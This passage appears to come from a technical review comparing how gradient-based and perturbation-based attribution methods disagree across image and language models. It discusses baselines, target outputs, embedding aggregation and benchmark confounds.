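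On ResNet-50, IG scored 0.92 and GI scored 0.86. On the transformer ViT-B/16, both scored 0.64, barely above the 0.61 for a random point. On EfficientViT-B2, IG scored 0.90 and GI scored 0.64. The two methods could have missed in different places on ViT-B/16, so their equal scores don't mean that their maps were the same.

In language models, gradient-based methods agree better about internal neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment in which LRP, IG and a third attribution method each selected 30 per cent of the neurons in Llama and Qwen models. The Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number that appear in either, was between 0.49 and 0.83, so the selections shared 66 to 91 per cent of their neurons. Two random selections would have an index of about 0.18. Selections based on weights or average activity had an index of at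 most 0.29 with those of the attribution methods.

Xie and Al-Moubayed likewise found that two gradient-based methods' scores for internal features correlated strongly with each other and moderately with Shapley scores. They also ranked the features using a probe, a small classifier trained on those features, and this ranking correlated with none of the three.

Agreement can also vary within a single network. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from SHAP, LIME, occlusion, GI and a method that multiplies attention by its gradient. The methods agreed well for specific categories such as tumours, where the model found 86 per cent of the cases, but much less for "general pathological conditions", where it found 6 per cent. The architecture was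 the same throughout, so the difference must come from the texts and what the model had learned about them. Perhaps when no word strongly supports a category, many words have similar small scores, and minor differences between methods decide which ones reach the top 20.

### Causes other than architecture

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and the quantity that a backward rule conserves. Changing any of these can change the scores for the same network.

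Attributions also depend on which output is being explained. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) explains three targets for a language model: one logit, the whole distribution over next words, and the model's uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens, the distribution and uncertainty versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

Some methods give nearly the same explanation whichever class is the target. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports rank correlations near 1 between the explanations of different classes for raw attention, attention multiplied across layers and a partial version of LRP. The correlation was below 0.05 for several other methods. Two methods may therefore agree about one class but disagree about another.

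For text, users must also combine the scores of a token's embedding dimensions. Suppose one word's scores are (3, −3) and another's are (1, 0). The second word ranks higher if the scores are added (0 versus 1), but the first ranks higher if their absolute values are added (6 versus 1). Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues add the scores to preserve their signs, which exposes GI to cancellation at normalization layers. In the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, GI and the plain gradient differ both in how they combine dimensions and in whether they multiply by the input. Taking the norm of the GI products would separate the two effects.

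Arras and colleagues left out IG because it needs a baseline, and in ordinary use there is no known correct attribution to tune the baseline against. Studies that include IG must also choose the number of steps, and near a normalization layer, even with 50 steps, the attributions can fail to account for most of the output.

Some differences between the networks in the August benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues may come from preprocessing rather than attention. The benchmark scaled the images for all eight networks in the same way. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues warn that this severely harms models trained on differently scaled images and invalidates their attributions, so there they used each model's own scaling. Scaling also determines which colour counts as zero, which affects both GI and IG with a zero baseline.

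Training affects how much explanation methods disagree, even when the architecture doesn't change. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between methods part of the training objective. Attributions from a single method can also vary with the model. In 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model often get different attributions even when their predictions match.

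The main studies control for different things:

| Study | Kept the same | Allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | Output explained, zero baseline | Trained weights of the networks compared |
| Krishna and colleagues | Prediction explained; large samples for methods that need them | Sensitivity or contribution; pixels or segments |
| Arras and colleagues | Logit difference; no baseline needed | How methods combine embedding dimensions |
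| Nishankar and colleagues, August | Images, target class, scaling of the maps | Model size and training |
| Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues | Network, category, number of top tokens | Probability for occlusion, logit for GI |

The August benchmark also took absolute values of all scores, so it doesn't measure disagreement about signs. Its networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the researchers say they can't separate the effects of architecture from those of size.

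None of the transformer studies in the table changes one component while keeping the rest of the network the same. Ancona and colleagues came closer by training digit classifiers with four activation functions. The removal experiments isolate a component better still. In those experiments, the GI–IG gap nearly disappeared in image classifiers without biases, and the error from LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small was 49 per cent.
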